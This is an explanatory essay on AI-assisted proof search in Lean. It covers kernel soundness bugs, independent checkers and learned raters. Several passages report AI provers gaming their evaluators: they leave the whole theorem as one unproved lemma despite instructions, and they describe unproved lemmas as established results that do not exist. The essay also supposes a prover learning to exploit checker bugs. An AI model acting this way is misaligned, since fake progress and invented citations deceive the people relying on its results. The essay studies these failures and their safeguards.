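Lean lets a file declare axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. A file could prove anything by declaring the theorem as an axiom, so checking programs accept only a short list of axioms. *Formal Conjectures* allows Lean's three standard axioms, which most ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on. The placeholder `sorry` counts as a forbidden axiom.

The list also excludes a shortcut that settles a calculation by running a compiled program. The result is usually right, but the proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its much smaller kernel. When Moalla and colleagues applied this rule to nine runs of AxProverBase, the earlier simple loop, 35 accepted proofs no longer counted, though the theorems may well be true.

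The kernel is a program and has had bugs, including soundness bugs, which can make it accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one in July 2026 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a release note from Lean (2026). The bug did not affect Comparator, which does much the same job as SafeVerify. Lean's developers made Comparator and recommend it for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

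Another bug that month was more serious. Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, published a Lean file made with AI assistance that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 eventually leads to 1. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the file claimed to prove that some number never reaches 1, but didn't identify one. Kumar then discovered that the same method would make Lean accept an outright falsehood. Lean's developers had a fix about an hour after receiving a bug report. According to their note (Lean, 2026), the bug could also get past Comparator.

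In September, the release notes for a new version of Lean (2026) described three more soundness bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. The developers fixed all three. Each bug required a deliberately constructed input, so the notes treat them as a concern for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work. A prover that keeps trying until the checker accepts something should probably count as an untrusted source, even if nobody built it to cheat, because a search or training loop that rewards acceptance could favour exploiting a bug if that were easier than proving the theorem.

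The main protection is a second, independently written kernel. According to slides by Lean (2026), a disagreement between two such kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. If each kernel wrongly accepted one bad proof in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would accept only one bad proof in a million.

Real errors are less independent than that. The Rust kernel nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz file, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single file could get past the unrepaired versions of both programs. One of the September bugs also affected both kernels. A second kernel therefore protects very well against accidents but less well against someone who studies both programs, although that person still has to defeat both at once.

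Lean's developers also compare kernels publicly in the Lean Kernel Arena. As of late November 2026, they had tested 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97. Nine of the others accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. A checker with a perfect score could still accept an invalid proof that isn't in the test set, so the organizers ask for new ones to add.

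Running a second checker need not take much computation. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check Lean's main library, while the fastest checker that made no mistakes in the tests took about one minute.

### Sketches that only look close to a proof

False results can get in through the statement or the kernel. The learned evaluators inside the search fail more often, but with less serious consequences. To see why Nexus failed on so many Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues randomly sampled the failures and read the unfinished sketches that the raters had scored highest. Many of these sketches left the whole difficulty of the problem in one unproved lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words.

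Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A proof sketch could restate this as a lemma, that for every n ≥ 2 there are primes p and q with p + q = 2n, leave the lemma unproved, and derive the conjecture from it in two lines. The file compiles and has only one gap, so it looks closer to finished than a sketch that might have ten gaps but contain a real idea.

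Tsoukalas and colleagues told the provers not to do this, but they continued. The raters had instructions to penalize circular arguments, but their rule against marking a sketch down for a gap that AlphaProof fails to fill may have worked against this. The rule is fair to a good sketch with a hard step, but it also protects a sketch whose only gap is the original problem.

For several problems, the best-rated sketches also left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result from the literature, but the researchers looked for these results and found that they did not exist. In an ordinary written proof, readers can't tell an invented citation from a real one without looking it up. In Lean, the lemma still has `sorry` in place of a proof, so the file cannot pass as finished even if a comment describes the lemma as a known result.

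The raters were evidently misled, because they gave the highest rank to the kind of sketch their instructions told them to rank lowest. It is less clear how badly they were misled, because their scores are relative. A hollow sketch could come first simply because every sketch for that problem was hollow, and Tsoukalas and colleagues do not say how often a better one lost out. They also don't measure how much work went into the hollow sketches, but it was probably a good deal, since the full agent chooses its starting points from the highest-rated sketches and a run could last 3,000 episodes.

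A system without raters can mislead itself in a similar way. In h1, the language model's only memory of previous rounds is a set of notes, so it tends to treat them as authoritative. If it wrongly concluded that a theorem was false, a note stating this as fact could misdirect every later round. Moalla and colleagues therefore require the notes to present such conclusions as the model's earlier beliefs, and allow only the file's contents and Lean's feedback to be stated as fact.

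### Wasted work and accepted errors

Suppose each episode spent on a sound sketch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the proof, and an episode spent on a hollow sketch has none. With 3,000 episodes on sound sketches, the chance of success is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. If the raters' errors send 80% of the episodes to hollow sketches, only 600 useful episodes remain and the chance falls to 45%. That is a serious loss when a run costs hundreds of dollars, but the errors don't make a false proof any more likely to pass the checker.

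Without a checker, the same kind of error reaches the user. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, best-of-1,000 returned a wrong answer 63% of the time, while an exact checker would almost always have found a right one. Extra attempts can make up for a poor evaluator if a checker then tests the answers, but can otherwise make the result worse.

People can review the results instead, but they are slower and less reliable. Ju and colleagues point out that even experienced mathematicians sometimes misjudge an argument and that errors survive peer review at leading journals. A hollow sketch takes much less effort to reject, because Lean lists the gap and nobody has to search for the flaw.

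The kernel does not protect against errors in the formal statement, which language models increasingly help to write. Most recent contributions to *Formal Conjectures* were prepared with AI tools, and reviewers use language models to compare them with their sources. If a model wrongly reports a match, the kernel will not detect the error. The manual review of Nexus's 44 integer-sequence results guarded against such errors.
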